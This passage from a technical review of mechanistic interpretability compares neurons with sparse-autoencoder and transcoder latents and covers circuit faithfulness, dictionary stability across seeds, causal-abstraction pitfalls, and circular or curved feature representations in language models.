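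Let $m(C)$ be the average preference for the correct verb when only the parts in circuit $C$ can vary. $M$ is the full set of parts and $\varnothing$ the empty set. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

The other measure, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the circuit and lets everything else vary. Suppose the intact model scores the correct verb 4 points above the incorrect one, and scores them equally when all the parts are fixed. If the difference is 3.8 when only the circuit varies, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. If the difference is 0.2 when only the circuit is fixed, its completeness is 0.05. A good circuit has faithfulness near 1 and completeness near 0, although the name "completeness" suggests that higher is better.

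About 200 units came close to both ideals, so units did as well as latents from sparse autoencoders. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP units, and the researchers counted each unit separately at each token, so 200 is a tiny share of the possible parts. Tests with two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

Units looked much worse than latents in earlier comparisons for two reasons. First, some comparisons had used the entries of an MLP layer's output as "neurons", although these are coordinates in the residual stream, where the argument for units doesn't apply. Using the actual units made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the method of scoring parts accounted for the rest of the gap. With integrated gradients, which averages derivatives over a series of intermediate activations, units still needed somewhat larger circuits than latents. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with RelP, which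 replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same value on the current input, then uses derivatives to estimate each part's effect. The number of parts a circuit needs therefore depends partly on the search method.

A small set of units can still have many interactions. When the researchers removed connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring units, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness. These units are still strongly entangled by Simon's standard. The test also left the attention heads working, so the 200 units are not the whole mechanism for agreement.

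A small circuit can contain units that people would find hard to interpret. In the agreement circuit, unit 12,056 in layer 19 has strongly negative activations on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are mostly on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Someone who rated the unit on text in many languages would probably call it polysemantic. The test sentences are all in English and follow fixed templates, so the unit's response to Spanish and Portuguese never affects the result.

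Ratings and circuit sizes can therefore disagree without either being wrong. A rating covers everything that activates a part, including inputs unrelated to the behaviour, whereas a circuit test covers only the chosen inputs and doesn't require a part to have one meaning. A latent that responds only to a rare phrase would get a good rating but contribute nothing to subject-verb agreement. Circuit size can also mislead, since *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* found a small circuit for a nonsense task.

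### Many latents are nearly units

Units and latents may perform similarly partly because many of them are nearly the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 open-source transcoders for latents that read from and write to almost the same directions as a single unit. They required a cosine (the dot product of two directions of length 1) of at least 0.6 or 0.7 for both reading and writing. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

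Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, such latents made up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of all latent activations. In the largest model tested, Gemma 3 27B, they made up 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of activations. They were much less common in early layers, so the case for learned directions is stronger there.

This overlap is less surprising for a transcoder than for some other dictionaries. An MLP layer's output is a sum of contributions from its units, so copying the most active units is an obvious way to imitate the layer. A dictionary trained on the residual stream wouldn't necessarily recover the same directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski mention that autoencoders trained on MLP outputs learn fewer latents of this kind.

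The copies aren't exact either. In the layer studied most closely, a latent was typically active about a third as often as its matching unit, in a subset of the same contexts. This may help explain why latents are easier to describe across their whole range, since a latent that is inactive for many of the unit's weaker activations has fewer meanings to describe.

Some latents also separate meanings that the units mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic units in layer 22. Some transcoder latents combine two to four units and respond specifically to red. When such a latent is active, each unit's activations form a cluster distinct from its unrelated uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that combining units can resolve genuine polysemanticity, but they aren't sure how far the model itself represents the cleaner concept.

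### Predicting what an intervention will do

A description of a part is more useful if it predicts what changing that part does. Arora and colleagues tested this with 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, their method found 257 units with large effects. They selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

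They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's description. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" unit made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions.

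These results show that some units have predictable effects, but the researchers picked the 23 units by hand and chose a convenient constant for each group. They didn't run the same interventions on matched latents, so the experiment can't show whether units or latents have more predictable effects. Hoang and colleagues found that steering along a latent can have the opposite of the intended effect, which is a reason for caution about latents but not a direct comparison with units.

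Arithmetic allows a closer comparison between units and transcoder latents. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B mainly to 28 units in layer 18, which write to a small subspace. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder latents that write to the same subspace. Most of the latents they found matched one of those units, and only the matching latents had strong effects on the answer. Removing the matching latents' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. An analyst using the transcoder would have found a real mechanism, but one that was already visible in the units.

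A more general test uses the Jacobian, the table of how small changes in a layer's input affect its output. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of an MLP layer with that of the transcoder meant to imitate it by treating each table as one long list of numbers and calculating the cosine between the two lists. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was about 0.3. Using only the latents that closely matched units also gave about 0.3, while using all the other latents gave only about 0.05. Across the late layers, keeping the same number of original units gave a cosine at least as high as the transcoder's.

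A cosine of 0.3 means that, even after the best possible rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian accounts for only about 9% of the squared size of the layer's true Jacobian. Someone who uses the transcoder to predict the effect of a small, arbitrary change to the layer's input will therefore often be wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether the same holds for larger interventions. The 9% figure doesn't mean that the transcoder gets 91% of the layer's behaviour wrong, because the Jacobian includes changes in directions along which real inputs may hardly vary.

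### What dictionaries fail to reconstruct

Even a full dictionary reconstructs a layer with some error, whereas the full set of units reproduces it exactly. One common measure of this error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the original vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that one transcoder trained on Llama 3.2 1B, with about 131,000 latents and 32 active per token, left about 15% of the variance in its layer's output unexplained. Such errors could build up when several layers are replaced at once.

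This fraction is a poor guide to how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. In the cat-and-car layer, a reconstruction that missed only 10% of the squared length lost the car completely. Conversely, if a layer's output is (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number, a reconstruction of (0, 1) misses about 99% of the squared length but leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore also measure the change in predictions directly, usually with the KL divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities stay the same.

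Across the models they tested, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that units can change a model's predictions less than transcoders do, but leave substantially more variance unexplained. They kept only the most active units in each layer, typically 32 to 128, set the rest to zero, and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. Without this correction, the units did worse than transcoders on both measures, and in Gemma 3 4B the fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, so predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

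The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the comparison wasn't entirely even, because they trained the correction partly to reduce the KL divergence and seem to have used the transcoders as released. A transcoder given the same extra training might have done as well.

Circuit diagrams can hide these losses. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that a full replacement model replaces every MLP output with the dictionary's reconstruction. A local replacement model adds the reconstruction error back, so it matches the original model on the input under study no matter how poor the dictionary is. The error appears in the diagram as a node without a description. In the agreement test, Arora and colleagues allowed error nodes into the autoencoder circuits if their estimated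 effect was large enough, so even a faithful circuit of latents could depend partly on something the dictionary hadn't captured.

Adding the error back lets researchers measure how much of the traced influence passes through identifiable parts instead of error nodes. On this measure, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders did better than the most active units when 10 to 100 parts were active per token. The TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested did not do better, so the result depends on how the dictionary was trained as well as on whether the parts are directions or units.

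## Whether learned dictionaries give one answer

Everyone who examines the same network finds the same units. But latents come from a second round of training, for which a researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, the type of autoencoder and the random seed, which sets the starting weights. If latents are the network's natural parts, different choices should produce roughly the same latents. Researchers have tested this by varying all three.

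### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can divide one latent into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from Bricken and colleagues. A small dictionary had one latent for text in base64, a scheme that writes computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes plain text.

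In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over some cases of a general one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent may stay inactive on "lion".

The sparsity penalty can cause absorption. Suppose the activation vector for "lion" is the sum of two directions at right angles, each at strength 1, one for the initial L and one for everything else about lions. A dictionary with a latent for each direction has a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the lion latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the vector by itself at strength 1.41, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours the dictionary in which the L latent is inactive on "lion". An analyst who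 then removes the L latent to hide initial letters from the model will leave the L of "lion" in place.

The penalty can also favour latents for combinations of features over latents for the individual features. In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, a dictionary with separate latents for colours and shapes needs two active latents for each object, while a larger dictionary with one latent for each combination, such as blue squares, needs only one. A large enough dictionary may therefore make a network's compositional code look like a local one.

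### Incomplete lists and divisible latents

Leask and colleagues call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means its members can't be divided further. They tested for completeness and atomicity mainly in one layer of GPT-2 small, using eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

One test of completeness is to insert latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the inserted latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, whereas a rise means the smaller dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice. Insertion tended to reduce the error when the latent's cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure",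 and the closest latents in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the error was higher than when it was inactive by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one. So small dictionaries miss some things entirely, as well as describing others too coarsely.

To test whether latents were atomic, they trained a further autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

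This is good evidence that latents share components, but weaker evidence that they consist entirely of shared components, because the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

### Changing only the random seed

Learned dictionaries differ even when their size, the model and the data are all the same. This is more surprising than a difference between dictionaries of different sizes.

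Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. An algorithm then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner when matched by the direction it reads and by the direction it writes, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. This standard is generous, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but only 42% of the latents met it. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

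Some of the latents without a partner were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of latents found in only one. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Dictionaries overlapped more when they were trained longer and less when they were larger.

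In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used 96 seeds, enough to estimate how often each latent reappears. Their main dictionaries had 16,384 latents each and were trained on the residual stream of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries contained a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. On average, a latent reappeared about 75% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 42%, because the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different, and the comparison used only the directions that latents write.

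The type of autoencoder made a large difference.

| Type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The types of dictionary that reconstruct the activations better are less consistent between training runs. More training doesn't solve this for TopK dictionaries, since the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

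The unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the unstable latents' lower activity. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings (fragments of words) 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

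The unstable latents are not random, since those of one dictionary lie mostly in the same lower-dimensional region as those of another, although the individual directions differ. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of the features in a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The dictionaries found the same region but divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid sets of latents.

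They also increased agreement by pooling the latents of several dictionaries, removing near-duplicates, keeping the latents most likely to reappear and training the result briefly. The new dictionary had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. However, the method requires several training runs, and because it selects latents for agreement, later agreement is weaker evidence that the latents are natural parts.

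### What each design takes for granted

Dictionaries trained from different seeds but with the same design share that design's assumptions, so they could agree with one another and all be wrong. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out some of these assumptions in *Projecting Assumptions*. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK dictionary keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents for each input, which suits concepts that point at different angles and all need the same number of latents.

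Both assumptions can fail. If three concepts lie along one line at strengths 1, 2 and 3, no single threshold isolates the middle one. Hindupur and colleagues made clusters of points in a plane, some of which no straight line could separate from the others. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on all of a cluster and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a separable cluster but never above 0.5 on an inseparable one. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it could use more latents at a time than the cluster had dimensions.

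Hindupur and colleagues' own design, SpaDE, makes a latent's activity depend on the distance between the activation vector and a learned point. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, and it had the most specific latents for several classes of photograph in the image model DINOv2. But SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and they tested only concepts that exclude one another. They conclude that an autoencoder "determines what can be seen at all", and they don't present SpaDE as the best design for every purpose.

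### Random networks and partly random dictionaries

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good test of learned features should give it a low score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored each latent by how well a language model's description of it predicted its activity. The random and trained networks got similar scores in many settings, especially in the larger models.

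Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while latents in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety. A random network still passes on which word it received, so a latent that responds to the word "lion" may be described correctly. The experiment therefore shows that a good description is poor evidence of a learned feature, but it does not settle whether the latents of trained networks are real.

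Stability across seeds is a better test than description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but descriptions of the latents could still score well.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents over a batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in language, TopK recovered 43% and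 the other three designs 7% to 9%, almost all of them common features.

TopK and BatchTopK had nearly identical stability in GPT-2, with 9.8% and 9.7% of latents unstable. The data were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that how consistently a design learns the same features is weak evidence of whether they are the right ones.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders with some parts fixed or constrained on Gemma 2 2B. Some kept their random initial directions, some had to keep each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, and some had a fixed random encoder. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on how well descriptions predict activity (0.87 against 0.90), how well single latents detect labelled properties (0.69 against 0.72), and targeted edits of the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

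The restricted autoencoders still learned a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and an autoencoder with fixed directions can learn when to use each one. So the result is stronger evidence against the tests than against the latents. Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that ordinary latents stay near their random starting directions during training, which would help explain why the random seed matters so much.

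### Realist, pragmatist and sceptic

A realist about features can accept all of this and attribute it to the method. The sparsity penalty is known to cause absorption, which a better objective might avoid. The realist can also point out that the stable latents account for most of the reconstruction and that few of them appear in a random network. Scale is harder for the realist to explain, because larger dictionaries are less consistent with each other, though they should be closer to a complete list of features.

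In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take a pragmatist view. They criticise the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition" and point out that splitting is a problem only for someone who assumes this. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

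Simon's hierarchies support this up to a point. Their levels nest, as proteins do inside cells, and the three base64 latents nest inside the original one in the same way. But a latent for blue squares belongs equally under blue and under square, so dictionaries of different sizes don't always form a hierarchy. Their divisions can cut across one another, as they do in Wimsatt's fruit fly. Different levels of detail also can't explain why two dictionaries of the same size differ.

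Much of the agreement between dictionaries must come from something about the trained network. If the method alone produced the stable latents, it should have produced them in the random GPT-2 as well. Some evidence still supports the sceptic's view that latents reflect the method, since ReLU and TopK dictionaries miss different things and partly random dictionaries score well.

Comparing designs with different assumptions could distinguish these views better than training more seeds of one design. A realist should expect such designs to converge as researchers fix their known flaws, and to recover features planted in a network. If the pragmatist is right, the dictionaries will keep differing, but researchers should be able to translate between them, and each should predict the effects of some interventions better than the others. The sceptic predicts that designs will agree only as far as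 they share assumptions, and that trained latents will guide interventions no better than partly random ones. The editing scores of 0.73 and 0.72 favour the sceptic, but they come from one kind of edit.

Joshi and colleagues offer the realist a more modest position. Evidence usually leaves several explanations that fit it equally well, and they argue that researchers should claim only what those explanations have in common. In the example of 20 features in a plane, researchers could claim only the plane. A wider range of experiments can rule out some of the explanations. For example, a magnet can distinguish a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one that looks and weighs the same.

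### Asking which variables support interventions

In causal abstraction, a framework developed by Beckers and Halpern and by Geiger and colleagues, the analyst proposes an algorithm that the network might implement, then asks whether each variable in the algorithm has a counterpart in the network that responds to interventions in the same way. The framework doesn't favor any kind of part in advance.

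The usual intervention takes a value computed for one input, the source, and puts it into the computation for another, the base. In the layer that stores cats and cars along the diagonals, suppose the base image has a cat of strength 3 and a car of strength 1, so its activation vector is (1.41, 2.83). The source image has no cat and a car of strength 2, so its vector is (−1.41, 1.41). If the algorithm has one variable for cats and one for cars, moving the cat value from the source to the base should give no cat and a car of strength 1.

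Swapping unit 1 gives (−1.41, 2.83), which represents a cat value of 1 and a car value of 3. Swapping unit 2 gives a cat value of 2 and a car value of 0, so neither unit is the cat variable. Rotating both vectors so that their coordinates are cat and car, swapping the cat coordinate, and rotating back gives the correct result, (−0.71, 0.71). Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

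The rotation here is an alignment map, an invertible function that converts activations into the coordinates in which the analyst makes the swap. Distributed alignment search learns this map from examples. The candidate variables are sets of units if the map leaves the activations unchanged, and sets of directions if it rotates them. The framework can therefore compare units and directions by the same standard. Williams and colleagues think it suits the pragmatist because it allows correct descriptions at several levels.

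According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an exact match between an algorithm and a network under interventions is not enough to locate each concept in the network. Locating them requires a constructive abstraction, which assigns every variable in the algorithm its own separate block of coordinates.

### When the map does the work

Even with separate blocks, the method depends on which maps the analyst allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no restriction on the map, any network can be aligned with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One is that different inputs give different activation vectors. The paper's definitions also imply that the algorithm and the network give the same outputs on ordinary inputs. Without such a restriction, the method can't serve its purpose of distinguishing between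 rival explanations of those outputs.

Roughly, the difficulty is that an unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm itself. If every input has its own activation vector, the map can identify the input from its vector, look up the value the algorithm's variable should have, and write that value into one coordinate. After the analyst changes that coordinate, the inverse map can send the result to whichever activation vector makes the network give the required output.

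Experiments confirmed that this happens with maps that researchers can train. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With flexible maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, which can't have come from anything the models had learned. They could also align the smallest trained Pythia models with the algorithm for the task, even though those models can't do it.

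The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. The general proof then no longer applies, but this restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. An analyst who relaxes it to look for nonlinear variables risks finding whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. As the Pythia models trained for longer, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy, so the complexity of a map does provide some information.

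Linear maps can also be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly. It has an extra unit that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. Suppose this unit outputs −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, while a separate direction has the value −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1).

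Suppose the map now uses the direction halfway between the two, (0.71, 0.71). The man's reading along it is −2.12 and the woman's is 0.71. Putting the woman's reading into the man's sentence adds 2 to both numbers and gives (0, 1), so the model predicts "are". The intervention makes it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses the gender unit. The map has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated one that changes the output.

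We can tell that the variable in this example is false because, without an intervention, the model still predicts "is" after "The woman next to the counter". A false variable that fitted the model's ordinary outputs would be harder to catch. Sutter and colleagues report finding such parasite features in real language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that high accuracy under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful.

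Another check is to split the map's direction into the two directions it combines. Changing the gender unit alone doesn't affect the verb, which shows that the model doesn't use that unit to choose the verb. In a real model, the analyst would first have to find those two directions, and the one that distinguishes the inputs might have effects of its own.

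## Representations that are not single directions

Most methods described so far assume that a feature is a single direction in activation space, and that the feature's strength is how far an activation vector extends along that direction. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, has a weak and a strong form.

The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some properties as directions. Few researchers dispute this, because they have found so many examples. The strong form is that all of a network's computation uses features represented this way. Work on dictionaries of features often adds the claim that people can recognise what each feature means from the inputs that activate it. If all of this were true, a long enough list of features would describe a network completely, and someone could check the list for dangerous features.

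### Doubts about the strong claim

More examples of linear features do little to support the strong form, because a method that looks for directions will find them. There are also reasons to expect exceptions. For example, a network might count how many times it has repeated an internal step, as a program does in a loop. Even if a direction stored this count, the texts that activate it might not reveal its meaning, because the count describes the calculation, not the text.

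We can also identify a feature without explaining how the model computes it. For example, if we find a direction for Arabic text, we know where the model stores the result, but not whether it only checks for Arabic letters or is sensitive to grammar.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can represent something tacitly, through what it is disposed to do, without storing it as a separate item. Suppose a chess program selects a move after searching many positions. A variable holds the selected move, but the reason for selecting it may exist only in the search as a whole. If a model represented a goal tacitly, a complete list of its features might not include that goal.

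Current language models probably don't contain a search like that, so the example shows only what is possible. There is also reason to expect directions wherever a network has to make a decision, because a unit's threshold divides activation space along a flat boundary, and one direction is perpendicular to it. This is a good argument for decisions, but a network may also carry information that it doesn't need to divide in two.

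Others reply that the strong form could be true even if many of the directions mean nothing to people. That possibility is hard to distinguish experimentally from the strong form being false. A clearer counterexample would be a structure that has a function in the network but isn't a single direction.

A more pragmatic reply is that features can be useful even if they aren't the network's own variables. If a network treats all blue cubes alike, an analyst can test it on blue cubes as a group instead of on every picture, much as programmers test software on one case of each kind. This doesn't support the strong form of the claim, but it makes it less important whether the strong form is true.

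### Weekdays in a circle

Some language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, which is a counterexample to the idea that every feature is a single direction (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*).

If Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle and each later day is 51.4 degrees further round, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so they have the same first coordinate. Along some other directions all seven days have different values, but no direction puts them in calendar order. With both coordinates, moving two days forward is a rotation of 103 degrees from any starting day.

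Any two features span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for when a plane contains a single feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of places might be independent, and a code with one direction for each breed of dog has parts that are never active together. The weekday circle fits neither description. If the first coordinate is 1, the second has to be 0, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence. Real activations never fit the definition exactly, so the researchers measured how closely they fit.

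To search for such features, they grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. They found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the claim that these models use the circles for arithmetic with days and months. A circle alone is not enough evidence for this claim, since Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its computation.

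These features are still linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace and the activation vector is a sum of contributions from different features. Engels and colleagues revised the superposition hypothesis by replacing its nearly perpendicular directions with nearly perpendicular subspaces.

### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a more complicated curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model can continue a text whose lines are all about the same width. To do so, it has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens.

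The average activation vectors for values of this count from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A weighted sum of activations still predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so accurate linear prediction doesn't show that a single direction stores the count. Gurnee and colleagues think the curve is a compromise between a separate dimension for every count, which would take up too much space, and a straight line, which would make different counts too hard to tell apart.

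Removing these six dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. In a 42-character line, replacing the average vector for 42 with the one for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the researchers changed only these six dimensions. Attention heads detect the end of a line by rotating the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match when a certain number of characters remain.

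Ten latents cover the curve. For instance, one is active at around 35 to 55 characters and another at around 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same representation. The latents were useful for finding the curve, because an earlier attempt without them had looked for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The curve gave a simpler explanation, since the latents divide one quantity into many interacting pieces.

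### Steering along a curve

If a model's states lie on a curve, an analyst who changes one state into another may get better results by moving along the curve than in a straight line. On the weekday circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre and far from every day. The midpoint of the arc is (0.22, 0.97), between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared moving Llama 3.1 8B's activations along a curve with moving them along a straight line, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The model's answer went through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours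 along the straight line.

They also measured how far the output probabilities were from a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs, and added up this distance over the whole route.

| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

This advantage is partly built in. The curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday on the way to Thursday, so one would expect the outputs to pass through those days too.

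In a more informative reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues specified a natural sequence of outputs and had an algorithm search for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. The search was limited to the 32 dimensions along which natural activations vary most, which may have helped it find the curve.

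The choice of path between two states matters more when the surface they lie on is more curved. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that straight paths between some pairs of a model's personas cross empty regions and produce incoherent behaviour. For other pairs, the states lie on a nearly flat surface, so the straight and curved paths almost coincide. *Curveball Steering* (2026) likewise reports that, on artificial data, steering along curved paths worked better than straight-line steering when the curvature was high.

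### A ring or seven states?

There are only seven weekdays, so the analyst interpolates the curve between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the points in between represent anything in the model.

They fitted the ring in Llama 3.1 8B as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, but steered at layer 2 instead of layer 28. Equal steps around the ring changed the output little near each day and rapidly between days. They mapped the model's sensitivity to small changes and found seven low points, one at each day. These insensitive areas extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, perhaps because late layers mainly represent the upcoming output. This may be why transitions were gradual in the earlier experiment.

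Engels and colleagues reported that references to early and late times shift a weekday's representation towards the neighbouring days, as they would if the positions between days represented the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times.

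They then used sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation along the ring towards the next day. This hardly affected the hour the model predicted, while a change of the same size in a direction off the ring shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't produce activations in the gaps between them, and the activations for weekdays in ordinary web text clustered around the seven spokes.

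Low sensitivity is only indirect evidence that a state occurs naturally, and the names of the days could produce seven steps by themselves. Excluding weekday words from the output weakened the pattern but didn't eliminate it. The weekdays still lie in a plane in calendar order, so their representation uses more than one direction, but it probably isn't continuous. The character count is a better candidate for a continuous representation because ordinary text contains lines of every length.

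### What a dictionary does to a curve

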